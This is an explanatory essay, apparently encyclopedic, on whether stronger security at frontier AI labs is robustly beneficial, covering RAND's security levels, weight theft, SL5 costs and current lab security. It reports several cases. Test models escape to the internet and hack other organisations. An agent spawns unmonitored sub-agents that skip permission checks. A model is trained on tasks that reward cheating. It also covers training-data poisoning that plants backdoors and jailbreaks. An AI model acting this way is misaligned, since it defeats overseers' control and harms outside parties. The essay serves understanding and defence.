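# Is stronger information security at frontier AI labs robustly beneficial?

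## What would be protected, and what does "robustly beneficial" mean?

Information security at frontier AI labs is the effort to stop unauthorized people from taking, using or altering what the labs make. A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and about what to do, agree that these labs should protect themselves better, though a few doubt it. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan calls stronger security a consensus view and suggests that it could make things worse, since a lab that nobody can steal from has more to gain by winning the AI race. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a lab protects, and from whom.

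### Weights, ideas and integrity

The obvious thing to steal is the model itself. A modern AI model consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very large collection of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data. Most of the model's abilities come from its trained weights, which can be copied like any other file.

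Much of the later work on lab security takes its vocabulary from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on this file by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation. Someone who wants to build a comparable model from scratch needs the data, the methods and the computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that, but still needs computing power to run the model, and needs the architecture, which an engineer might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, about four to every three words). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than eleven trillion words of use. These figures are from 2024 and apply to models of that time, but the file is worth stealing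 because running a model costs so much less than making one.

The thief also gets more than a paying customer does. A customer uses the model through the lab's servers, where the lab can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who holds the weights is not subject to these controls. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on the highest level of lab protection, adds in the talk *Security* (2025) that the thief can remove the safety training.

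Model weights are large, which helps the defender. RAND assumes terabytes for a frontier model, so a lab can watch for large transfers. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, so the lab can keep a few copies of the weights behind an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights themselves.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building models, are much harder to contain. Examples include an architecture, a recipe for cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a trained model cheaper to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some take only a few sentences to explain. Experts at the workshop behind that study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current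 language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Stolen weights and stolen techniques are also useful in different ways. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but that model becomes outdated as the field advances. A stolen technique is no use until somebody trains a model with it, but it can then improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen the method before its inventors published it would have had no new model to run, but could have made all its later models more usable if it had the computing power, data and engineers to train them. The weights are therefore worth far more than the technique to a criminal gang, while the technique may well be worth more to a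 company or state with its own data centres.

The two assets overlap a little, because an expert who studies stolen weights can recover some of the ideas behind them. But a lab can protect one well and the other badly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, warns of firms with strong security around their products and weak security around their trade secrets, and reports that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. How secure a lab is therefore depends on which asset is meant.

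An attacker can do harm without stealing anything. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines secret or unauthorised changes to a model, its training data or the machines that train and run it. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests will usually catch sabotage. Subversion is harder to find when it takes the form of a backdoor, a behaviour that lies dormant until a certain phrase or setting triggers it. Because a model learns its behaviour from examples, a backdoor planted through poisoned training data leaves no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find, unlike one in normal software.

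Poisoning a model takes surprisingly little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers who planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents. Those models are small by frontier standards, so applying the result to a leading model is an extrapolation, but the number of documents needed did not grow much with model size over the range tested. In 2025, outside the laboratory, a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards.

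Pliny never had to break into DeepSeek, so better protection of the weights would not have helped. Protection against theft can still help protect integrity, though. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, spies first get inside a lab to study how it filters its training data, then write poisoned data that will pass the filter. Thiergart adds that if China catches up with the United States, American labs will have less to lose from theft, but both sides will have more reason to sabotage each other. Of the three things a lab can protect, integrity is also the only one it can protect without denying anyone else a capability. Someone who wants powerful AI to be widely available has an obvious reason to object to securing weights, but much less reason to object to a lab making sure that nobody has tampered with its model.

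### Security and secrecy

Security means stopping people from taking or altering an asset, while secrecy means withholding facts about it, such as what a model can do or that it exists. People often confuse the two, and some objections to lab security are really objections to secrecy.

A lab could keep its weights on a few isolated machines and still publish what the model can do, how the lab tested it for dangerous abilities and what went wrong in the tests. Very little of this information would help anyone copy the weights. Labs already publish some information that doesn't give up their weights, such as plans for managing the risks of more capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such plans in 2025.

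Suppose a lab tells the public nothing and leaves copies of its weights on researchers' laptops, which Thiergart said in 2025 still sometimes happened. Regulators and customers would be uninformed, but an intelligence service that got into the right laptop would have the model. Secrecy may spare the lab some attention, since nobody targets a model they have never heard of, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who is already in the network. Outsiders also can't tell this lab from an equally secretive one with excellent security.

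Security and secrecy can vary independently up to a point, but some security measures work by limiting what people know. Under a need-to-know rule, an employee learns only what the job requires. A compartment is a more formal version, a set of people, files and machines whose information nobody outside may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list both among the measures for protecting ideas, along with separate nondisclosure agreements for each compartment, review of publications and social media posts, and restrictions on foreign travel.

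How much secrecy these measures require depends on the asset. Nobody needs to know the numbers in a weight file, so a lab can lock the file and leave its staff free to talk about most other things. Protecting an idea, however, means limiting who knows it. A review process that catches a leaking training trick also gives managers an opportunity to hold back an embarrassing safety result. They don't have to use it that way, and the same list of measures includes protected channels for whistleblowers. Publishing what a model can do also sometimes reveals the idea behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Once one was on the market, outsiders could notice the concept and reverse-engineer it.

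### RAND's five levels

The strength of a lab's security is usually measured on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). From these interviews and published cases, they identified 38 attack vectors, or routes by which somebody could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. These include software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each route would be for each of five classes of attacker, assuming in most cases that the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. The researchers placed each defence against a given route in the lowest security level at which the matching attacker could plausibly use that route.

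| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources |
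| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's efforts, but only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most of its attacker's operations. "State-proof security" in the sense of SL5 therefore means a good chance of withstanding a determined leading state, but no guarantee.

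The feasibility scores are expert opinion, and RAND describes them as a conceptual centre of mass of the views it heard, not as mathematical averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels, which matter most for rivalry between states. Some thought that the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is more hopeful about one part of the problem. It argues that developers could use proven technology to build strongly protected centres for running models, if they accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

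Some of the people who write about AI security also sell it. One of the 2024 report's six authors worked at Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. He and two colleagues from the company later co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which discloses that Irregular might profit if others adopted the paper's recommendations. This commercial interest is a reason to be somewhat careful with judgements about how much security AI labs need, but not to discard the scale, which mostly describes attackers and defences.

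The scale measures how well a lab protects its weights against theft. It leaves out integrity and the poisoning of training data, so a lab could meet the whole SL5 benchmark and still train its next model on poisoned text.

### Robustly beneficial

A measure is robustly beneficial if it is better than not acting under every serious view of the risks. For each such view v, let D(v) be the expected value with stronger security minus the expected value without it, as a careful holder of that view would calculate it. Stronger security is robustly beneficial if D(v) is positive for every v. This is stricter than being beneficial on average, which requires only that the sum of the D(v), weighted by each view's credibility, is positive.

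Suppose a security programme's effect, measured in some common unit, is +10, +4 or −2 under three equally credible views. The average is +4, so the programme is worth doing in expectation, but it is not robustly beneficial because people who hold the third view believe it does harm. A second programme with an effect of +0.1 under all three views is robustly beneficial but, on average, one-fortieth as valuable. The test depends only on the sign of the effect, not its size. People who disagree only about size can still agree to go ahead and argue about the budget. Disagreement about sign is worse because one side expects more security to do more damage.

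Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, recommend a slightly weaker standard for AI policy in general: policies should stay helpful, "or at least not harmful", if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They argue that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, as well as by how much. For example, they think nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, might make catastrophic risks worse. They don't list lab security among nonproliferation policies, but it is similar enough that a test of whether it is robustly beneficial should include their view.

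The test counts only "serious" views because anyone can invent a scenario in which a security measure ends in disaster, and no measure would pass if every such scenario counted. A reasonable reading is that a view is serious if informed people hold it for reasons they can state and the evidence has not refuted it, though borderline cases remain open to argument. The test also concerns expected outcomes, so security can be worth having on a given view even if it would turn out badly in some of the futures that view allows for.

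A measure that fails the test isn't necessarily bad. A related rule for decisions under deep uncertainty, the maximality rule, holds that one should strictly prefer an option only if it has the higher expected value under every probability one finds plausible. *A note against the maximality rule*, an online post, illustrates it with someone who puts the chance that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting the pause is better at the top of that range and worse at the bottom, so the rule permits supporting it, opposing it or doing neither. The post understandably objects to the rule, which gives no guidance exactly where people want some. Similarly, if some serious views favour stronger lab security and others don't, then leaving the labs as they are isn't robustly beneficial either, and somebody has to weigh the views against each other.

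The answer may also depend on the level of security. RAND stresses that extra defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weakness elsewhere, and that one poorly guarded spare copy of a model can defeat the other protections. Moving from SL2 to SL3 would probably keep out criminal gangs and terrorists but not the leading states. That is a large gain if the main concern is terrorists using a stolen model, but it changes little, for better or worse, if the main concern is competition between the United States and China. Security that could keep out the leading states would change that competition, but it would also require far more of the lab, including networks with no connection to the outside world.

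The effect also depends on how many labs strengthen their security. If one lab does and a competitor with a nearly equal model does not, a thief can steal from the competitor instead. The first lab has protected its business, but the world is not much safer from a stolen model. If all labs strengthen their security, thieves lose that alternative, but others also lose any benefit they drew from the leaks. Someone could consistently want SL3 at every lab and have doubts about SL5 at any of them.

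## Why do people with opposite views of AI risk support stronger security?

Many people who write about AI risk want the labs to go well beyond SL3, and they tend to rely on an argument that seems to work for almost any view of that risk. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a short version in 2023, which 80,000 Hours included in its podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He says that nearly every story of the future going well has a part where "no evil person steals the AI weights and goes and does evil stuff". He thinks this is true "no matter what risk of AI you're worried about".

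### The argument in steps

1. Whoever steals a powerful model will probably use it less carefully, or more maliciously, than the lab that made it.
2. The lab cannot get a stolen model back.
3. The thief can remove the model's safeguards.
4. The lab's other safety measures therefore last only as long as the lab keeps the weights to itself.
5. So everyone who worries about what powerful AI might do, whatever the exact worry, gains when a lab prevents a theft.

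The claim that thieves can remove safeguards has the best evidence, mostly from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out the separate programs that screen questions and answers, and safety training has proved hard to make permanent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews attempts to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. These attempts have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and further training on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best methods. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model to new data.

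A lab that never meant to release a model's weights has less reason to make the model resist tampering, so a stolen closed model's safeguards are probably no harder to remove than those of a downloaded open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tamper resistance as a key goal for open-weight models, and achieving it would weaken this part of the case for security.

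Stealing a model is irreversible in much the same way as releasing it openly, which according to *Beyond the Binary* comes with "no undo button". But theft may not make the model available to everyone, as an open release does. An intelligence service that stole a model to help its own country's companies, for example, would have little reason to post it online.

A stolen model also goes out of date. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, says that whether this limits the model's value depends on what one is worried about. In a contest between countries, it matters that the lab will soon have something better, though the thief might still gain years. But a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the lab has built a better one. Nevo worries most about this second case.

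The premise that a thief will be worse than the lab is easier to accept if the thief is a terrorist than if it is a rival company or government. Zabel and Muehlhauser, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote in 2019 that theft would probably raise the odds that "malicious or incautious actors" deploy transformative AI first. Karnofsky wanted "the people with good values controlling more of the more powerful AI systems". That goal supports security at the labs only if the people running them have good values, or at least better values than the thieves. Someone who thinks that OpenAI is as reckless as its Chinese competitors can't use the premise in this form.

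A weaker form of the argument still holds even if thieves are no worse than labs, because each theft adds another holder of the model who might cause a disaster. If each holder independently has a 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster with five holders is nearly 10%. This assumes that extra holders only add risk. If some used the model to defend against the others, the risk might grow more slowly or even fall.

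The claim about other safety measures is true of the lab's own controls but less true of defences outside the lab. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and software makers can fix flaws in their products, no matter who has the model. These defences may not be good enough. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, the biologist Kevin Esvelt complains that people in biosecurity are still arguing about whether to require DNA screening at all.

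### What each camp hopes to gain

People who fear misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend, mostly hope that stronger security will leave more time to make AI safe. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected theft to intensify races between developers, who would then deploy their systems hastily, with too little time for alignment research and safety checks. The most detailed version of this worry is in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the scenario that worries him most, China steals a model that can do AI research just as American labs are about to use such models to build their successors. China does the same, and the American lead disappears. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while one or two months would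 leave none.

Karnofsky thinks security is worth having even if a state can eventually defeat it, because a few months' delay may let the lab build a better system before the state steals the current one.

This camp also wants protection against the model itself. Aschenbrenner calls security "the first line of defense against uncontrolled or misaligned AI systems". A model that tried to copy itself out of a lab would meet many of the barriers that stop a human thief, such as limits on outgoing traffic and on which accounts can read the weights. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems (Center for AI Safety, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*; Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). The following month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and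 security efforts* (2026) listed "hacking out of Anthropic systems" by the company's own models as a risk, alongside the theft of weights.

The two kinds of protection overlap only partly. A human thief usually has to get in first, while a model already runs on the lab's machines and may have permission to use many of them. A lab could therefore defend well against outsiders and still fail to contain its own model. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure as the fifth most cost-effective priority in AI security.

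People who fear misuse care less about time than about who can use the model without supervision. They have a strong reason to guard the weights of any model that could help with a biological weapon, including models that the lab no longer sells. Hiding algorithmic insights matters little against terrorists, who could not afford to train a frontier model.

Aschenbrenner speaks both for people who fear a rival state and for people who fear misalignment. He argues that the United States is spending enormous sums on AI and restricting China's access to chips while leaving its best ideas almost unguarded. He guesses that the chip restrictions raise computing costs for Chinese labs about threefold, and that American labs' secrets could be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power. In 2024 he thought the theft of weights would become a problem soon, since a stolen GPT-4 would not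 have helped China much, but that labs needed to protect their ideas immediately. These estimates depend on his forecast that the leading labs would pull far ahead of open models. That forecast was reasonable when labs had largely stopped publishing, but according to the Singapore Consensus, advanced open-weight models lag by only several months.

There is also a less hawkish reason to want a national lead. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggests that a country well ahead may find it easier to propose a deal to slow down. If two countries are level, either might win by breaking the deal.

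People who fear that a small group will use AI to seize power have the most mixed reasons. They don't want a would-be dictator to steal a model, and they especially don't want anyone to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition that makes a model serve one person or group. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems could also plant such loyalties once they do much of the work of building new models. These are all reasons to protect integrity. But Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, points out that this camp also wants to spread AI widely, so that no group has a decisive advantage in computing power or algorithms. Protecting a lab's algorithms from everyone else works against that goal.

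Labs also have commercial motives for security that don't depend on beliefs about catastrophe. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run a model, observes that for many AI companies the trained model is the whole product. A competitor with a copy could sell access to it without paying to train it. This motive is dependable but limited, because a company has no commercial reason to spend more on security than it expects to lose from theft. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A lab that slows its research by 10% to protect its secrets may fall behind its American competitors, but if they all accept the same delay, the country keeps most of its lead. Gekker and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially.

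Karnofsky also worries about "mind crime", the mistreatment of AI systems that might have experiences. A thief could run and retrain such a system with nobody watching.

A company can advocate open weights and still want the most capable closed models protected from theft. When more than 50 companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling open-weight models essential to American leadership, they did not ask labs to release every model. According to the Center for AI Safety, the letter leaves room for "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems".

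### Protection from criminals or from states

These camps agree more on the need for stronger security than on how strong it should be. The table below matches each worry to RAND's scale. The matches are approximate because RAND designed the levels around attackers, not views of AI risk.

| Main worry | Attackers who matter most | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Criminal groups and insiders | SL3 for the weights |
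| Misuse by a smaller hostile state | Its intelligence services | About SL4 for the weights |
| A rival great power | Leading states | SL5 for the weights, and comparable protection for ideas |
| Misaligned AI | Leading states, careless developers and the model itself | SL5, plus containment of the model |
| Seizure of power | Insiders, perhaps including the lab's leaders | Integrity checks and limits on what one person can do |
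| Lost revenue | Competitors, criminals and departing staff | Usually SL3 |

Almost everyone has a reason to want SL3. Someone worried mainly about terrorists gains less from going further, unless they expect a state to steal a model and then leak it or pass it on. Fears about rival powers and misaligned AI are the main reasons to pay for security that can keep out states. A misaligned model may be dangerous in anyone's hands, but thieves with large data centres, including leading states, are best able to build something more dangerous from it.

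The fear of a power grab fits the scale worst. A chief executive who may lawfully give orders about a model doesn't need to steal it. Keeping outsiders away from the weights doesn't prevent that kind of power grab, but requiring several people to approve any change to the model might. Aschenbrenner's list of measures against foreign spies includes approval by several people before anyone runs code, so some controls serve both purposes.

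In 2023, Wiblin raised the objection with Karnofsky that even the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which a large state would happily pay. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, and that a state also has to consider the risk of getting caught, particularly if other countries would punish it. This is a fair reply for people who value delay, but it helps less if the worry is a model that must never get out. Wiblin suggested that labs should perhaps not train such a model. Karnofsky rejected that as a plan unless the whole world agreed to it indefinitely.

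### How broad is the agreement?

The 80,000 Hours compilation introduces one extract as Tantum Collins "on why infosec is a rare AI issue that unifies everyone". Collins had worked on AI policy at DeepMind and the White House. In the conversation, though, Wiblin is the one who makes the point. He argues that strong cybersecurity for frontier models looks good both for national security and for avoiding extinction, and guesses that most other people would think it good "or at worst neutral". Collins agrees. People who think it neutral wouldn't obstruct a coalition, but a measure that makes no difference on one serious view is not quite robustly beneficial.

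Zabel and Muehlhauser called their argument "a common view", but only among people who had studied the alignment and strategy of advanced AI for several years. Several of these speakers also belong to a fairly small network. Karnofsky co-founded the organisation that employed Zabel and Muehlhauser, and Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023) discloses that this organisation was also 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The same page notes that Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic. These facts make the speakers' agreement weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though they don't make the argument wrong.

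Gekker and colleagues drew on a wider group of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. But they were choosing among ways to improve AI security, so the ranking can't show whether people outside the field think better security would help.

Karnofsky has become more cautious. In 2023 he called security "quite robustly important". By October 2025, when he was working at Anthropic, he had started to think labs should put more emphasis on integrity, which means protecting models from sabotage. Protecting one company's weights does little while a state can steal a similar model elsewhere. But if attackers sabotage seven of ten companies, the world still has three whose models work as intended, so each company's effort counts. He also doubted that anyone could be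 very confident about whether their work on AI helps or hurts. Wiblin estimated that efforts such as improving security, if they matter at all, have about 60 to 40 odds of helping rather than hurting over the coming decades. Karnofsky found that more reasonable for limited goals than for the very long-run future, where he thought the odds were barely better than even.

Critics dispute several steps of the argument. Some doubt that theft adds much harm when a rival can catch up through its own research or by training its model on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Others question whether a lab with a secure lead would spend the extra time on safety, since labs also have more reason to race for a lead that nobody can steal. Critics who fear concentrated power reject the assumption that a powerful model is safer with the lab that made it than with whoever might take it.

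## How secure are the labs now, and what would state-proof security cost?

The leading labs can probably keep out most criminals, but not a determined state. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab should withstand criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

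Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact level, which could be higher or lower because outsiders miss weaknesses as well as unadvertised defences. The objection doesn't affect the larger finding, because Anthropic had already conceded in August that it could not stop the strongest attackers.

### What the labs admit

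That concession is in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that the company designs its protections for model weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope, along with states that combine several zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's makers). Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers.

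RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so the first exclusion may partly explain why Anthropic falls short of it. Anthropic added the exclusion to its own standard in May 2025, shortly before applying that standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against employees with access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this might be a large reduction in security, since Anthropic had not said how many employees had such access. The change is minor if only a few administrators have it, but the exclusion could apply to much of the research staff if everyone who experiments directly on a model has it.

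Anthropic lists ten controls to protect its model weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. The public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. The redactions are sensible if the caveats would help a thief, but they prevent outsiders from judging how good the controls are.

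### Break-ins, but no confirmed theft of weights

In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The break-in took less than 72 hours, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026), and was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

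The Hacktron case suggests that RAND's descriptions of attackers are getting out of date. In 2024 RAND described the SL3 attacker as ten professionals working for several months, but three people with a capable AI model may now be able to do some of what used to take a larger team. The case doesn't show that OpenAI is below SL3, because an attacker who breaks into a company should still face further barriers before reaching its weights.

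In April 2026, contractors at companies that label Anthropic's data used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview. They had access for about two weeks, and Anthropic closed it off within 90 minutes of learning about it. They could use the models but did not get the weights. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's systems during tests also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

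No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, but this is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. An intelligence service has no reason to announce its success, and the company may keep the theft quiet or never discover it, since copying a file leaves the original in place. Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted many jobs. An agent that had only read something it shouldn't have would have been much harder to notice.

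Anthropic expects weight security to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and AI is strengthening attackers faster than defenders can improve. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as labs check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, because these measures close off easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

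### What SL5 would demand

The most detailed plan for state-proof security comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that take years to prepare. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to.

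The central measure is for the lab to develop, train and use its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. The network would contain "weight enclaves", the only places where a computer could access the weights directly. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers normally explore a model by typing commands and seeing the results, but they could not do this in an enclave.

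A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored in two bytes each, so the file is two terabytes. If the enclave can send out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who captured all of that traffic would need 200 days to get the whole file. Ten gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens of text, which is plenty for a few thousand human users. But 10,000 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each would produce about 170 gigabytes a day, and a limit high enough for them would let a thief get the whole file in about 12 days.

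These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the draft, and the thief would still have to get the data out of the wider air-gapped network. But they show that the limit protects less as a lab uses more AI workers. That is awkward because a lab whose AI does most of its research is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

The limit also makes it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Labs would have to move any data above the limit on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative and accept that distributed training may be infeasible.

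The buildings would follow American government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, where possible, no windows. Staff would fall into five tiers by what they can access. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this.

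Suppliers would have to meet security requirements and pass them on to their own suppliers, and the lab would inspect components for tampering. The lab would also hold incoming data in a separate area until it had screened the data for poisoned or otherwise malicious content. Thiergart and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

Some of the hardware doesn't exist yet either. SL5 requires AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or can physically tamper with the chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the main processor for this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attack. Designing new security features into a chip takes years, so the work has to start well before a lab needs them.

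The timetable may be too slow. Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the task force's target. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it put most of its effort on the prototype into testing how much isolation would reduce productivity, and did not build physical security to match.

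### What it would cost research

The buildings, guards and special chips would be expensive, but slower work is probably the larger drawback. Rosen, quoted in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says the labs would need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Each of these measures would slow research. If fewer people have access to the newest model, fewer people can experiment on it. Those who do have access must wait for approvals, and may not be able to take large results out of the isolated systems. Researchers also hear less about what other teams have found, so they repeat mistakes and miss useful ideas.

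Outside software is another problem, because researchers at a frontier lab rely on a huge number of free packages, some maintained by a single volunteer. A lab could write its own replacements, but new software with few users tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than software that thousands of people have tested. The lab would also need to hire more engineers, any of whom might be a spy.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage thinks a single company could not sustain a security measure that slowed research by 50% or annoyed researchers into leaving for a competitor. Like Gekker and colleagues, Brundage therefore wants governments and philanthropists to fund security research.

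For someone worried about misaligned AI, the more important question is whether stronger security would slow safety research more than capabilities research. Suppose it slows a lab's capabilities research by 20% and its safety research by 30%. By the time the lab reaches a given level of capability, it will have done only 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, of the safety work it would otherwise have done. If the two figures were swapped, it would have done about 14% more. If a less secure competitor sets the pace, the lab gets no extra time, so a 30% slowdown in safety research means 30% less safety work.

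Safety research would arguably suffer more than capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can try many ideas on small models that need little protection, and use the largest model only for what works. Some safety questions, such as whether a model will deceive its monitors, concern only the strongest models. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs access to the weights and can produce a lot of data. Under the SL5 draft, researchers would have to do this work inside the enclaves, where nobody can write code interactively.

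But training also needs the weights, and the draft would confine it to the enclaves too. The restrictions on moving data between buildings would hurt a giant training run much more than a typical safety experiment. Plenty of safety research also needs only a model's answers, which researchers could get elsewhere on the isolated network.

SL5 security could slow some parts of an experiment more than others. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, the company trained one of its larger models on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested how the model behaved in simulated hacking exercises. If SL5 protections covered that model, the training would have to happen inside an enclave, which would slow it a lot. The tests would slow down less, because they needed only the model's outputs and could run outside the enclave.

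Anthropic's company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which began in April 2026, is the best real example of which work security displaces. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and the product teams paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the company's requirements for returning to normal work. In this case the visible losses fell mostly on products and capabilities research, while some kinds of safety work gained people.

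That effort was temporary and fell well short of SL5, so it is weak evidence about the effects of working under strict restrictions every day. Anthropic's prototype could provide better evidence, but the company's October update gives no figure for lost productivity. The claim that safety research would suffer more is therefore plausible for interpretability and for experiments that retrain the strongest models, but unproven for safety research as a whole.

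### Can anyone protect a file in daily use?

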